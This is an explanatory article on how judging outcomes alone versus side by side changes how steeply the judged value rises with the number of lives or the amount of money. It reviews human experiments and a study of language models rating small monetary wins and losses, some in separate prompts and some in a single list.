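# Do language models value numbers of lives differently when outcomes are judged alone and side by side?

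## What is the difference between judging outcomes alone and side by side?

Psychologists call it joint evaluation when a person judges two or more options side by side, and separate evaluation when a person judges each option alone. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews experiments in which people ranked the same options one way under joint evaluation and the opposite way under separate evaluation. People often give more weight to quantities, such as the number of lives at stake, when they can compare options than when they see only one. *When Is More Better?*, a review of how people value larger and smaller amounts, lists separate evaluation among the causes of this insensitivity to size.

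Researchers now ask the same kinds of question of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The models rate outcomes or choose between them, and researchers use the answers to estimate what the models value. If the models' answers shift as people's do when outcomes are judged side by side rather than alone, those estimates depend on whether each prompt (the text given to the model) contained one outcome or several.

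Suppose a language model rates two programmes from 0 to 100, one that saves 100 people and one that saves 1,000. Under separate evaluation, where each programme is shown alone, the smaller might get 60 and the larger 87. Under joint evaluation, where both are shown together, they might get 9 and 90. These numbers are invented to illustrate the difference. The larger programme rates higher both ways, but the gap is 27 points under separate evaluation and 81 under joint evaluation.

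Scope sensitivity is how much a judgment changes when the quantity at stake changes. To show it across more than two quantities, researchers plot a valuation curve of an outcome's judged value against its size. The steeper the curve, the greater the scope sensitivity. If the curve is flat, a hundred lives and a thousand get much the same rating.

### The shape of the curve

The most common formula for such a curve is a power function:

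V(N) = kN^ρ

In the formula V(N) = kN^ρ, V(N) is the judged value of saving N lives, k is the value of saving one life, and the exponent ρ (rho) sets the shape of the curve. Dividing V(10N) by V(N) gives 10^ρ, so going from 10 lives to 100 multiplies the value by the same factor as going from 100 to 1,000.

| Exponent ρ | Value of ten times as many lives | Value of a hundred times as many | Lives needed to double the value |
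|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | 2 times as many |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 4 times as many |
| 0.16 | 1.4 times | 2.1 times | about 76 times as many |

You can also work backwards from the ratings to the exponent. In the invented example, the joint ratings of 9 and 90 differ by a factor of ten, which gives an exponent of 1. The separate ratings differ by a factor of 1.45, which gives an exponent of 0.16. The value 0.16 comes from *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026), which estimated exponents of about 0.16 to 0.20 when two models rated small sums of money one at a time, and 0.87 to 0.98 when the same models rated the sums in a single list. These estimates are for money, not lives.

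*Scope Insensitivity* (Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues, 2015) applies the same formula to lives, with different letters. An exponent of 1 means that every life adds the same amount. An exponent below 1 means that each further life adds less than the one before, which psychologists call psychophysical numbing. Economists call the exponent the scope elasticity. In an example from *Scope Elasticity of Willingness to pay in Discrete Choice Experiments* (Dugstad, Grimsrud and colleagues, 2021), an elasticity of 0.4 means that a 10% improvement in the environment raises what people will pay for it by about 4%. As the exponent approaches 0, the curve turns into a step, where something is worth more than nothing but the amount hardly matters. *Music, pandas, and muggers* (2004) reports nearly this shape in people who value things by feeling, and a straighter line in people who calculate.

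The other common shape is logarithmic:

V(N) = a + b log₁₀N

On a logarithmic curve, a tenfold increase in the number of lives adds a fixed amount, b, to their value, whereas on a power curve it multiplies their value by a fixed factor. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, fitted a logarithmic curve to human judgments about lives. Their 25 participants imagined being government ministers with up to £100,000 to give to each of several flood-protection projects, and gave roughly £13,800 more for every tenfold increase in the number of people saved.

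Over a short range, a logarithmic curve and a power curve are hard to tell apart. Both can pass through ratings of 60 for 100 lives and 87 for 1,000, but for a single life the logarithmic curve predicts a rating of 6 and the power curve about 29. An exponent therefore summarizes the responses to the quantities tested and is a poor guide to quantities far outside that range.

### Order, responsiveness and proportion

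Ratings can be sensitive to numbers in several senses, and they may meet one standard but not another. The weakest standard is that saving more lives should never get a lower rating. People sometimes fail to meet even this one. *Valuing life* (Slovic, 2024) describes experiments in which donations fell as the number of children in need rose.

Responsive ratings must be in the right order and also differ by enough to notice. Slovic doubts that anyone would feel a difference between saving 87 lives and saving 88 if the two cases came up separately. Few people would object to such a small difference going unnoticed. Ratings of 85.0 for 100 lives and 85.4 for 1,000 are harder to accept, even though they are in the right order.

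Proportion is the strictest of these standards. It requires ten times the value for ten times the lives, an exponent of 1.

Statistical tests often fail to separate these cases. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, reviewed surveys asking people what they would pay for public goods. The standard test in that field checks whether the response to a larger good is statistically significant, but not whether it is close to the right size. In the vast majority of the studies they reviewed, the size could not be assessed. The problem is worse for language models, because another thousand answers cost little. With enough answers, a gap of 0.4 points on a 100-point scale will be statistically significant.

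How large a response should be is partly a matter of judgment. In a 1994 clarification quoted by Dugstad and colleagues, the economist Kenneth Arrow and other members of an expert panel on such surveys explained that the panel had objected to estimates that are "implausibly unresponsive" to the size of the damage. They accepted that no test could determine what counts as implausible without considering the context.

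### What the two modes mean for a language model

Separate evaluation is hard to arrange with people, because someone who rates the 100-life programme on Monday may remember it when rating the 1,000-life programme on Tuesday. Hsee and colleagues therefore call evaluation purely separate only when different people see different options, and they treat separate and joint evaluation as the ends of a continuum.

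The pure form of judging alone is easy to arrange with a language model. Developers usually reach a model through a stateless interface, which carries nothing over from one request to the next. In the documentation for its Claude models, Anthropic tells developers to send the full conversation history with every request, since the interface keeps none by default. A newer optional feature can store a conversation for a short time, so an experimenter would have to leave it off. The same model can then rate a programme in one prompt about 100 lives and another in a separate prompt about 1,000, with no memory of the other prompt either time, which no human participant can do.

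Even when a model judges one outcome alone, it still draws on what it learned in training, including a great deal of text about disasters, charities and death tolls. The wording of the prompt can also introduce an unintended comparison. For example, a scale that defines 100 as "saves a million people" gives the model a second outcome to compare with the first.

In joint evaluation, a model receives all the outcomes in one prompt, usually as a numbered list, and returns a list of ratings. The model writes its answer in order, and each new piece of text depends on everything before it. The first rating therefore depends on all the listed outcomes, and the tenth depends on those outcomes plus the nine earlier ratings. The other items remain in the prompt even when the model is instructed to treat each one independently.

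In an intermediate case, the outcomes arrive one at a time but the model's earlier answers stay in the prompt. Marks and Vollberg call this the memory condition. They pasted the previous questions and answers above each new question, so the first question stood alone and each later one came with more to compare it to. The order of the questions matters here, whereas it cannot when every prompt is fresh. Unlike with a list, the model must also give its early ratings before it has seen the later outcomes. If it gives 60 to the 100-life programme and then meets one that saves 1,000, it can rate the second at most 40 points higher. In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, Lemli and Landy (2025) use the term "sequential evaluation" for a close counterpart in human studies.

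An experimenter could also write the model's earlier answers. Anthropic notes that developers may write earlier turns of a conversation themselves. The experimenter could give the 100-life programme an invented rating of 20 in one run and 70 in another, then measure how much the model's next rating changes.

A model can give two different ratings when sent the same prompt twice, whether it judges outcomes alone or side by side. For each next piece of text, the model computes a probability for every candidate, and the software then usually draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less likely candidates, with higher temperatures picking them more often. Marks and Vollberg requested a temperature of 0.5, though some of their models accept only a fixed setting. They did not seed the random draws, so an exact rerun could give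 different answers.

Researchers deal with this by collecting many answers and averaging them. Marks and Vollberg ran 30 simulated participants per model in each condition of their main experiments. Each participant was a batch of requests to the same model, with somewhat different stimuli or orders, so the spread among them is not the same as disagreement among 30 people.

### Ratings and forced choices

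Whether outcomes are judged alone or side by side is separate from the kind of answer requested. A rating gives each outcome a number and can be used in either mode. A forced choice is always a joint evaluation, because it shows the respondent two outcomes together. The respondent must pick one and cannot call them equal.

The two kinds of answer also give different information. Anyone who values lives at all should choose saving 1,000 people over saving 100, whether their exponent ρ is 1 or 0.16, so that choice shows which outcome they value more, but not how much more. To measure the difference, a researcher has to offer harder trade-offs, such as a choice between saving 100 people for certain and saving 1,000 with probability p. A respondent who multiplies value by probability will find the two equally good when p = 10^−ρ, which is 10% for an exponent of 1 and 69% for an exponent of 0.16.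 But a respondent who dislikes risk would also hold out for a high chance, so a researcher can't tell from the choices alone whether the cause is a low exponent or a dislike of risk.

Comparing ratings made alone with choices made between pairs therefore changes both the task and the number of options in view. Lemli and Landy warn that research on people typically does this, so a difference that looks like an effect of rating versus choosing may come from seeing one option versus two. Marks and Vollberg make the same point about their models, noting that a choice always involves a comparison, unlike a rating made in isolation. A cleaner design keeps the question fixed and varies only whether the options are seen alone or together. In one hiring study that Hsee and colleagues describe, everyone stated the salary they would pay a job candidate, and which candidate was offered more depended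 on whether people saw one applicant or both.

### Is a flat curve a mistake?

If every life counts equally and nothing else matters, value should rise in proportion to the number of lives saved, which means an exponent of 1. Dickert and colleagues take this as one defensible standard and mention others. When losses threaten the survival of a whole group, each further life may be worth more than the last, which means an exponent above 1. The philosopher John Taurek denied that the value of saving one person can be added to the value of saving another. On his view, someone who can save either one person or fifty should flip a coin.

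Economists expect an exponent below 1 for ordinary goods, because a tenth loaf of bread is worth less than the first. Dugstad and colleagues explain that standard assumptions about preferences allow the scope elasticity of willingness to pay to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, even very close to 0, partly because money spent on one good can't be spent on others. This defence is weaker for ratings of how valuable a rescue is, because raters don't spend any money when they give a high rating.

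A curve that changes with presentation needs an explanation, whichever shape is right. Lemli and Landy, writing about medical treatments, argue that asking in a different way changes nothing about the treatments, so people with consistent priorities should reach the same conclusion each time. Their argument is aimed at reversals, where the better option in one format becomes the worse one in another. The two rescue programmes show no reversal, because the one rated higher alone (87 against 60) is also rated higher side by side (90 against 9). Only the size of the gap changes, and that may be because raters read the scale differently. A rater who sees one programme may take 100 to mean "a very good thing to do", while a rater who sees a list may take it to mean "the best of these". Even so, 60 and 87 cannot serve as measurements of how much a model values lives until someone has explained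 why the same model answers 9 and 90 when it sees both programmes.

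## How do people value larger numbers when options are seen alone and together?

Since the early 1990s, psychologists have compared how people judge options seen alone and side by side. The best-controlled experiments use consumer goods, because a researcher can change one feature of a product and keep the others the same. Experiments about human lives are less well controlled, and the most thorough of them compare groups of only one to six patients.

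### Dictionaries, ice cream and dinner plates

In the best-known experiment, from *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students in Chicago to imagine that they were music majors shopping for a second-hand music dictionary, with $10 to $50 to spend. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both would pay an average of $27 for the larger one and $19 for the smaller. Students who saw only one would pay an average of $20 for the larger and $24 for the smaller. The evidence for a difference between the two groups who saw a single dictionary was weak by itself (p = 0.1), but the price gap changed far more between seeing one dictionary and seeing both than chance would produce.

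All the students answered the same question, so the reversal came from whether they saw one dictionary or both. But the larger dictionary was also the damaged one, so the experiment can't show how much students who saw it alone valued the extra entries.

Hsee removed that trade-off in a 1998 paper, which Hsee and colleagues describe in their review. Students imagined buying ice cream on a beach. One vendor put 8 ounces into a 10-ounce cup, and another put 7 ounces into a 5-ounce cup, so it rose above the rim. Students who saw both servings would pay more for the 8 ounces. When each student saw only one serving, those shown the 7 ounces would pay more than those shown the 8.

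Hsee found the same thing with dinnerware in a clearance sale. One set had 24 pieces, all intact. The other had the same 24, plus seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones. People who saw both sets offered more for the one with 31 intact pieces, but among people who saw only one set, those who saw the 24-piece set offered more.

Hsee called this the less-is-better effect. A person who sees only one serving can tell whether the cup is overfull or underfilled, but not whether 7 ounces is a lot.

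### Birds, bears and people

In a 1992 survey that Hsee and colleagues cite, Desvousges and co-authors asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. Each respondent saw one number of birds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Increasing the number of birds a hundredfold raised the average by 10%, so if the amount is treated as a power of the number of birds, the exponent is about 0.02.

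No one in the bird survey saw all three numbers together. Hsee and colleagues predicted that the amounts would have differed more if each person had seen all three. They cited a 1998 study by Frederick and Fischhoff, who found that people were much more sensitive to size when each valued several goods of different sizes than when each valued one.

Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013) tested both modes in an experiment on polar bears, in *Magnitude, Time, and Risk Differ Similarly between Joint and Single Evaluations*. According to Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, people who saw one number would donate no more to save 200 bears than to save 100, while people who saw both would donate almost twice as much for the 200. The exponent was therefore roughly 0 when people saw one number and nearly 1 when they saw both. Marks and Vollberg found a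 similar pattern in language models rating sums of money, but the polar bear experiment used only two quantities, both of them numbers of animals.

Early experiments with human participants mostly compared one person with a group. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations*, asked people for real contributions. In their second experiment, as Erlandsson describes it, people who read about one identified child gave more than people who read about a group of identified children. "Identified" usually means the reader gets a name, a photograph or a personal story. People who read about both gave equal amounts to each, but when forced to choose, they picked the group more often.

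In a third experiment, Kogut and Ritov also asked about emotions, and they attributed the larger gifts to the stronger feelings that a single identified victim evokes. That explanation now looks less certain. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the identified victim effect* reports a preregistered replication of an experiment from a companion paper that Kogut and Ritov published the same year. The 2,003 American participants were no more willing to contribute to a single identified victim than to a single unidentified one.

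The effect is also inconsistent when people see the options together. In *The influence of identifiability and singularity in moral decision making*, Wiss, Anderson and colleagues (2015) used joint evaluation in all three experiments. In two of them, identifying a single person made participants no more willing, or less willing, to allocate vaccines to that person.

Other experiments on human lives involve thousands of people, but keep the number saved constant and vary the number at risk. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, found that saving the same number of lives seemed more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk. In one scenario, participants saw more benefit in saving 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 than 4,500 in a camp of 250,000. They were responding to the share saved, which was 41% in the smaller camp and 2% in the larger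 one.

A small study by Dickert and colleagues shows that this preference for high shares can coexist with a belief that lives count equally. They asked 41 people in Vienna to imagine distributing up to €5,000 in a village of 100 people with a severe food shortage. Participants saw three graphs, in which aid rose in proportion to the number of people in need, rose ever more slowly, or fell as the number grew. They rated the proportional graph highest, and most chose it as their own policy.

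The same people then chose between a project that would save 102 of 115 people from starvation and one that would save 105 of 247. About two thirds preferred to save the 102, so seeing both totals together didn't make most people favour the larger number. However, the totals differed by only three lives, while the shares saved were 89% and 43%. Dickert and colleagues also acknowledge that favouring a high share can be reasonable when the aim is to keep a whole group alive.

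### Ten experiments on patients

Erlandsson ran the most systematic comparison of how people value human lives when options are seen alone and together. In ten experiments, 9,187 online participants read about hypothetical medical projects and answered the same questions in every experiment. Each experiment tested a familiar tendency in helping, such as favouring relatives over strangers.

In some comparisons, both projects treated the same number of patients. In others, choosing the project with the favoured patients meant treating two fewer people, either four instead of six or one instead of three.

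About 200 participants saw each project alone and rated it from 0 to 100 on three questions, such as how good it seemed. In each joint condition, about 60 to 70 participants rated two projects side by side. A similar number had to choose one of the two, and Erlandsson suggested that those who found the projects equally attractive use a random number generator. The table shows the results for comparisons in which one project treated fewer patients. A positive gap means participants gave the higher rating to the project that treated fewer patients.

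| Fewer patients | More patients | Rating gap, seen alone | Rating gap, seen together | Chose fewer patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 in need | 6 of 100 in need | +29 | +16 | 46% |
| 4 of 5 in need | 6 of 100 in need | +24 | +12 | 38% |
| 1 relative | 3 strangers | +7 | −5 | 70% |
| 4 Americans | 6 Poles | −3 | −4 | 47% |
| 1 identified child | 3 unidentified children | +1 | −23 | 13% |
| 1 identified adult | 3 unidentified adults | −4 | −28 | 13% |
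| 4 treated now | 6 treated in a year | −1 | +9 | 80% |
| 4 children | 6 adults | −2 | −3 | 60% |
| 4 with healthy habits | 6 who smoke, drink and overeat | −1 | −6 | 59% |
| 4 women | 6 men | −4 | −8 | 31% |

The shift is largest when one option helps an identified victim. When participants rated projects alone, one for a single identified child with cancer scored 80.1 and one for three unidentified children scored 79.5. Side by side, the scores were 63.4 and 86.8, and only 13% of those who had to choose picked the single child. The experiment on adults with COVID-19 showed the same pattern. When both projects treated three patients, participants rated the identified group slightly higher, whether they saw the projects alone or together. This suggests that they valued identification, but less than treating two more patients when they could compare the projects.

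When participants rated the two projects side by side, they still preferred the one that saved a higher share of those in need, but the preference was roughly half as large as in separate ratings. It disappeared when participants had to decide between the projects, as those who divided a budget split it about evenly and neither project had a clear majority in forced choices.

In the table, the ratings clearly reversed only for relatives. Participants rated the project for one relative higher than the project for three strangers when they saw each alone. When they saw both, they rated the project for the relative lower, but 70% chose it.

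Seeing the options together also created a preference for earlier treatment. When participants saw each option alone, they rated treating six patients now and treating six a year later almost equally, at 72.8 and 70.0. Side by side, the scores were 81.5 and 57.7. This preference was strong enough to outweigh two additional patients, so seeing options together does not always lead people to favor the larger number. The result is hard to reconcile with the 2013 paper by Hsee and colleagues, which found that people were more averse to delay when they saw options alone.

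The comparison of four women with six men comes closest to isolating the effect of numbers. When the numbers were equal, participants rated the women's and men's projects within a point of each other, whether they saw them alone or together, so most of the gap in the unequal case should come from the two extra patients. That gap was 3.9 points alone, which might be chance, and 7.9 points together. These scores correspond to exponents of about 0.14 and 0.28, so seeing the projects together doubled the response but left it far from proportional, which would be an exponent of 1. The polar bear donations came much closer to proportional, perhaps because donations have no upper limit, while ratings stop at 100.

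When participants had to choose between a project treating six women and one treating six men, 78% chose the women, although other participants had rated the projects equally and split a budget between them almost evenly. Erlandsson explains such results with the prominence effect, an older idea from choice research. When people can't call two options equal, they tend to pick the one that is better on the feature they consider more important, even if that feature barely affected their ratings. A very slight preference can therefore produce a lopsided vote. In the experiment on nationality, the American project beat an equally large Polish one by 57 choices to 10, although its lead in the joint ratings was 3 points.

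These experiments are limited as evidence about large numbers. Erlandsson notes that the difference between six and four is small. The participants were English speakers on two paid survey sites, and nobody's treatment depended on their answers. The budget question also differed between modes. Participants who saw one project divided money between it and unspecified "other projects", while those who saw two divided it between the pair. The ratings are better evidence of the effect of comparison because they used the same questions in both modes.

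### Why a number is hard to judge alone

Hsee's explanation is the evaluability hypothesis. A person can understand a number, care about it and know that more is better, yet not know whether that particular number is good. Hsee and colleagues give the example of a traveller who learns that a hotel room in an unfamiliar country costs $50. The traveller knows how much $50 is, but not whether it is cheap for a room there.

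To judge a number, people need something to compare it with, such as the usual value or the best and worst possible values. Hsee and colleagues predicted how ratings of options seen alone would change as people get this information. Without any of it, people give every value a middling rating, so the curve of ratings against values is nearly flat. Once people know the average, the curve approaches a step, with values below the average rated as bad and values above it as good. Once they know the best and worst values, the curve rises steadily, and more steeply when the range is narrow.

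In one experiment, 294 students acted as admissions officers and rated an applicant from 0 to 10. The applicant had taken a fictitious foreign exam, and each student saw only one score.

| What the students knew | Score of 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Scores run from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

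Adding one sentence about the range widened the gap between the lowest and highest scores from 0.7 to 5.3 points, even though nobody compared two applicants.

The same kind of information can also prevent a reversal. Hsee asked 202 students what they would pay for two CD players. One held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a rating of 0.01%. The students knew only that lower distortion meant better sound. They offered more for the lower-distortion player when the players were judged side by side ($228 against $204), but more for the 20-disc player when the players were judged alone ($256 against $212). Hsee then told other students that most players have ratings between 0.002% and 0.012%. These students offered more for the lower-distortion player both side by side ($222 against $186) and alone ($222 against $177).

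Hsee and Jiao Zhang later extended this into general evaluability theory. In this theory, how easily people can evaluate an attribute depends on whether they see options alone or together, what they know, and the nature of the attribute. People can feel whether a room is too cold without outside information, but most people need a comparison or some expertise to judge the size of a diamond. Attributes with only two possible values are also easy to evaluate, since anyone who sees a torn cover knows that the alternative is an intact one.

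A number of lives shown alone is hard to judge on all of these criteria. It has no second number beside it, most people don't know how many lives a typical programme saves, and it has no natural maximum. A share of lives is much easier to judge because people know it runs from 0 to 100%. This would explain why "4 of 4 patients" scored 29 points higher than "6 of 100" in Erlandsson's separate ratings. Participants would have found it hard to tell whether six patients was a lot, but easy to see that 6% was low.

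When people have no figures to compare, they may judge an outcome against others in its category. Hsee and colleagues describe a study by Daniel Kahneman, Ilana Ritov and David Schkade about two problems, multiple myeloma (a blood cancer) among the elderly and cyanide fishing around Asian coral reefs. People considered the cancer more important when they saw the problems together, but the fishing more important when they saw each alone. On Kahneman's account, people who saw one problem alone compared the cancer with other threats to human health, where it looked minor, and the fishing with other ecological problems, where it looked serious. Separate ratings of human lives and other goods may therefore not be comparable, because the raters may have used a different standard for each.

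Evaluability alone doesn't predict which attribute will matter more once all of them are easy to evaluate. To predict that, Erlandsson uses a second property, justifiability, from a 2019 paper by Li and Hsee. An attribute is justifiable if people think it ought to influence the decision. The number of people helped is highly justifiable, since most people agree that helping more is better. A name and a photograph are less so, since few people believe that they make a patient worth more. As these two properties predict, Erlandsson found that identifying a patient could compete with helping more patients when people saw each project alone, but that the number of patients mattered more when they saw the projects together.

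Erlandsson did not measure justifiability separately, which weakens this account. He inferred it from which attributes participants prioritized when comparing options, so it can't independently explain why they prioritized them. He also does not explain why participants found it easier to justify treating four people now over six next year than treating one identified patient over three others.

The evidence for evaluability is stronger. In the hiring study, Hsee also asked students to rate, from 1 to 4, how clear an idea they had of each attribute of the candidates for a programming job. They gave 3.7 to a candidate's grades and 2.1 to the number of programs the candidate had written in an unfamiliar language. As evaluability predicts, grades mattered most when students saw one candidate, and the number of programs counted for more when they saw both.

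### Feeling and calculation

Another explanation is that the effect of number depends on how people arrive at a value. *Music, pandas, and muggers* found that value rises less steeply with number when people go by feeling than when they calculate. According to the paper, emotionally rich subjects and presentations encourage people to go by feeling, and drier ones encourage them to calculate. A photograph of a child in danger should therefore make the number of children count for less.

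*Affect as an Ordinal System of Utility Assessment* proposes that feelings scale poorly because they rank options without measuring the distance between them. If so, feelings are of little help in valuing an option seen alone. Erlandsson cites Ritov and Baron's related finding that emotional reactions predict people's attitudes to policies better when they see the policies separately than when they see them together.

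Feeling may even lead people to value larger numbers of lives less than smaller ones. Dickert and colleagues describe a study in which compassion declined as soon as more than one child was in danger. They distinguish this from psychophysical numbing, in which each additional life still adds some value. A decline in compassion could help explain the falling donations that Slovic describes.

Explanations based on evaluability and on feeling often predict the same flat curve, but they suggest different remedies. If people can't tell whether a number is large or small, giving them a typical figure or a range should help. If they aren't using the number at all, they need a reason to calculate. Dickert and colleagues mention a technique that provides one without introducing a second programme. The researcher first asks people what they would give to help one person, then what they would give to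 help the whole group. People like to be consistent, so they tend to raise the second answer.

However, encouraging people to calculate can reduce giving. Dickert and colleagues report that when researchers told donors about the bias towards identified victims, gifts to the identified victim fell and gifts to the others did not rise. Adding background statistics to an appeal for one identified person also lowered donations. The curve relating value to the number of lives can therefore become straighter either because people value large numbers more or because they value small numbers less. Dickert and colleagues also cite work by Gong and Baron as a challenge to the claim that emotional material reduces sensitivity to numbers.

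### Do people ignore numbers they see alone?

Some experiments find that people value larger numbers more even when they see only one option, which seems to count against the whole account. Erlandsson compared favoured patients with less favoured ones, but his tables also allow a comparison between larger and smaller groups of the same kind of patient, with different people rating each group. In nine of the ten experiments, the larger group got the higher average rating.

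Ratings rose most clearly with the number of patients when the patients were identified. For children with cancer, the rating was 87.3 for a project with three children and 80.1 for a project with one. For adults with COVID-19, it was 70.1 for three and 56.2 for one. About 200 people rated each project, so gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The effect is still weak, since tripling the number of patients raised the ratings by 9% and 25%, which gives exponents of about 0.08 and 0.20. When the comparison was between six patients and four, the gap was typically around 3 points, and in the experiment on healthy habits the larger group was rated slightly lower.

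These results are compatible with evaluability, which does not require a perfectly flat curve. Hsee and colleagues point out that people usually know something about an attribute. Even the students with no information about the exam rated higher scores slightly higher, probably because they had experience with other exams. Most people likewise have some sense that three patients is better than one. The theory also predicts that people who know a scale well will be strongly sensitive to differences on it, even in separate evaluation.

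In some studies that seem to show people responding to numbers seen alone, participants had seen more than one number. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler's participants gave more money to flood projects that protected more people, but each participant considered several projects and could use the earlier ones as a guide. In the bird survey, each person saw only one figure, and answers barely varied with it. The type of number may also matter. Dickert and colleagues cite evidence that people respond more to the number who have already died in a disaster than to the number still at risk, perhaps because they use deaths to judge how severe it is.

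Another objection is that separate evaluation compares different people, who use rating scales differently, so a real effect may get lost in the variation between them. This can explain why a difference isn't statistically significant, but not why the average difference is small, because random variation between groups doesn't tend to pull their averages together. Erlandsson compared the evaluation modes by average differences for this reason, and the large shifts for identified victims are shifts in those averages.

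### When comparison exaggerates

Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue in *Distinction Bias* that joint evaluation also leads to errors, because people who see several amounts together overestimate how much the difference between them will matter to someone who experiences only one. They studied happiness with everyday outcomes, not lives.

In one study, 249 students imagined that they had compiled a book of their own poems and were selling it on campus. Some students saw four possible outcomes together and rated how happy they would be with each on a nine-point scale. Their average ratings were 1.7 for no buyers, 3.3 for 80, 6.3 for 160 and 8.5 for 240. Other students each saw only one of the outcomes, and the average ratings were 2.2, 7.1, 7.6 and 7.9.

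Students who saw the whole list rated 240 buyers 5.2 points above 80, while students who saw only one outcome rated it 0.7 points above. The list had the opposite effect on the difference between no buyers and 80, which was 1.7 points on the list and 5.0 alone. Students who saw one outcome treated selling some copies as good news and selling none as bad, and the exact number made little difference. On the list, 80 was disappointing because students could compare it with 240.

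Imagined happiness may differ from actual happiness, so Hsee and Zhang also had students carry out a task. Students who read 25 positive words, such as "love" and "win", were no happier afterwards than students who read 10. Students who compared the tasks in advance expected the longer list to make them happier. Another group heard about only one task, and their predictions resembled the answers of students who did it, so the error came from comparing the tasks rather than from prediction itself.

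The bias can lead to bad decisions. In another experiment, Hsee and Zhang offered Chinese students a choice between recalling a failure while eating a 15-gram chocolate and recalling a success while eating a 5-gram one. About 65% chose the failure and the larger chocolate. But among students who were assigned just one of the options, those who recalled a success with the small chocolate were much happier than those who recalled a failure with the large one. Their ratings were 2.4 and −0.7 on a scale from −4 to 4. The size of the chocolate made no measurable difference to these students' happiness.

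The bias does not appear with every attribute. When Hsee and Zhang replaced the number of buyers with a professor's grade for the poems, from A to D, the separate and joint curves were almost identical. Students know what a B is worth without seeing an A beside it. Hsee and Zhang consider attributes this familiar to be the exception.

Distinction bias applies only partly to lives. A list of death tolls could well exaggerate how differently people would react to each disaster if they heard about it alone, just as the list of book sales did. But Hsee and Zhang could call choosing the larger chocolate a mistake because they could check the choice against how happy the students were afterwards. The value of a rescue doesn't depend on how the rater feels about it. If 200 people survive instead of 100, the second hundred gain as much as the first, even if someone who reads about only one rescue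 would feel the same about either number.

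## Do models' ratings flatten when each outcome has its own prompt?

Models' ratings do flatten for small sums of money. Marks and Vollberg asked language models how it would feel to win or lose a few pounds. Two models rated a win ten times larger only about one and a half times as high when each sum had its own prompt, but about nine times as high when all the sums were in one list. No published experiment appears to have made this comparison with numbers of lives.

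*Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) reported an early hint that models judge single options somewhat as people do. A GPT model reproduced another version of Hsee's less-is-better effect, in which people judging each gift alone find an expensive scarf more generous than a cheap coat, even though the coat costs more. The effect was much stronger in the model than in people. But testing whether a valuation curve flattens requires the same model to rate the same quantities both alone and together.

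### The task and the prompts

Marks and Vollberg adapted their task from a human experiment in *Models of Affective Decision Making* (Charpentier, De Neve and colleagues, 2016). In each prompt, they told the model that it was about to pick one of two shapes at random. In some prompts, it would win a stated sum if it picked the correct shape and get nothing otherwise. They then asked how the model would feel if it won, with the instruction "Respond with a single number from -50 (Very Unhappy) to 50 (Very Happy)." Other prompts replaced the win with a loss. The 20 sums ranged from £0.20 to £12, and each appeared as a win and as a loss, making 40 outcomes.

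Marks and Vollberg use "feelings" to mean the ratings that a model produces when asked. They do not claim that the models feel anything, and no real money was paid.

They collected ratings in three conditions: one outcome per prompt, one outcome at a time with the model's earlier answers in view, and all 40 outcomes in a numbered list. The list prompt included the instruction "treat each trial as a separate, independent scenario". A model that fully followed it would have given the same ratings as in separate prompts.

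The experiment tested nine chat models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.2, and one base model, which was trained to continue text but not to follow instructions or behave as an assistant. Only OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 were tested in all three conditions, with 30 simulated participants in each. The other seven chat models rated outcomes in separate prompts only.

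### From nearly flat to nearly straight

Marks and Vollberg fitted the same power function, V(N) = kN^ρ, to the ratings, with separate curves for wins and losses. Here N is a number of pounds and k is the rating for £1. The last three columns of the table are calculated from their fitted curves for wins.

| Model | What was in view | Exponent, wins | Exponent, losses | Rating for £1 win | Rating for £10 win | Ratio |
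|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | One outcome | 0.16 | 0.17 | 26.7 | 38.6 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 nano | Earlier ratings | 0.34 | 0.45 | 20.8 | 45.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | Full list | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.6 | 15.3 | 9.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | One outcome | 0.20 | 0.17 | 18.4 | 29.2 | 1.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Earlier ratings | 0.56 | 0.53 | 11.0 | 39.9 | 3.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Full list | 0.96 | 0.87 | 4.6 | 42.0 | 9.1 |

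For both wins and losses, the two models were least sensitive to the size of the sum when each outcome had its own prompt, more sensitive when they could see earlier ratings, and most sensitive when they saw the full list.

A second experiment repeated the test with share prices. The model had to imagine seeing in a trading app that a stock was up or down by between 0.2% and 12%, without remembering whether it owned the stock. It then rated how it would feel to find that it did. In separate prompts, the exponents were 0.26 to 0.43, so a price move ten times larger multiplied the rating by about 1.8 to 2.7. With earlier ratings in view, the exponents were 0.52 to 0.68, and the same increase multiplied the rating by about 3.3 to 4.8. In the list, they were 0.98 to 0.99, and it multiplied the rating by almost 10.

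The separate ratings were less flat for shares than for the shape game. Evaluability may be one reason. A model has probably learned that 12% is a large move for a share in one day, but it has no reference for what counts as a large win in an unnamed game. Marks and Vollberg did not design the experiments to test this explanation, and the two tasks differ in other ways.

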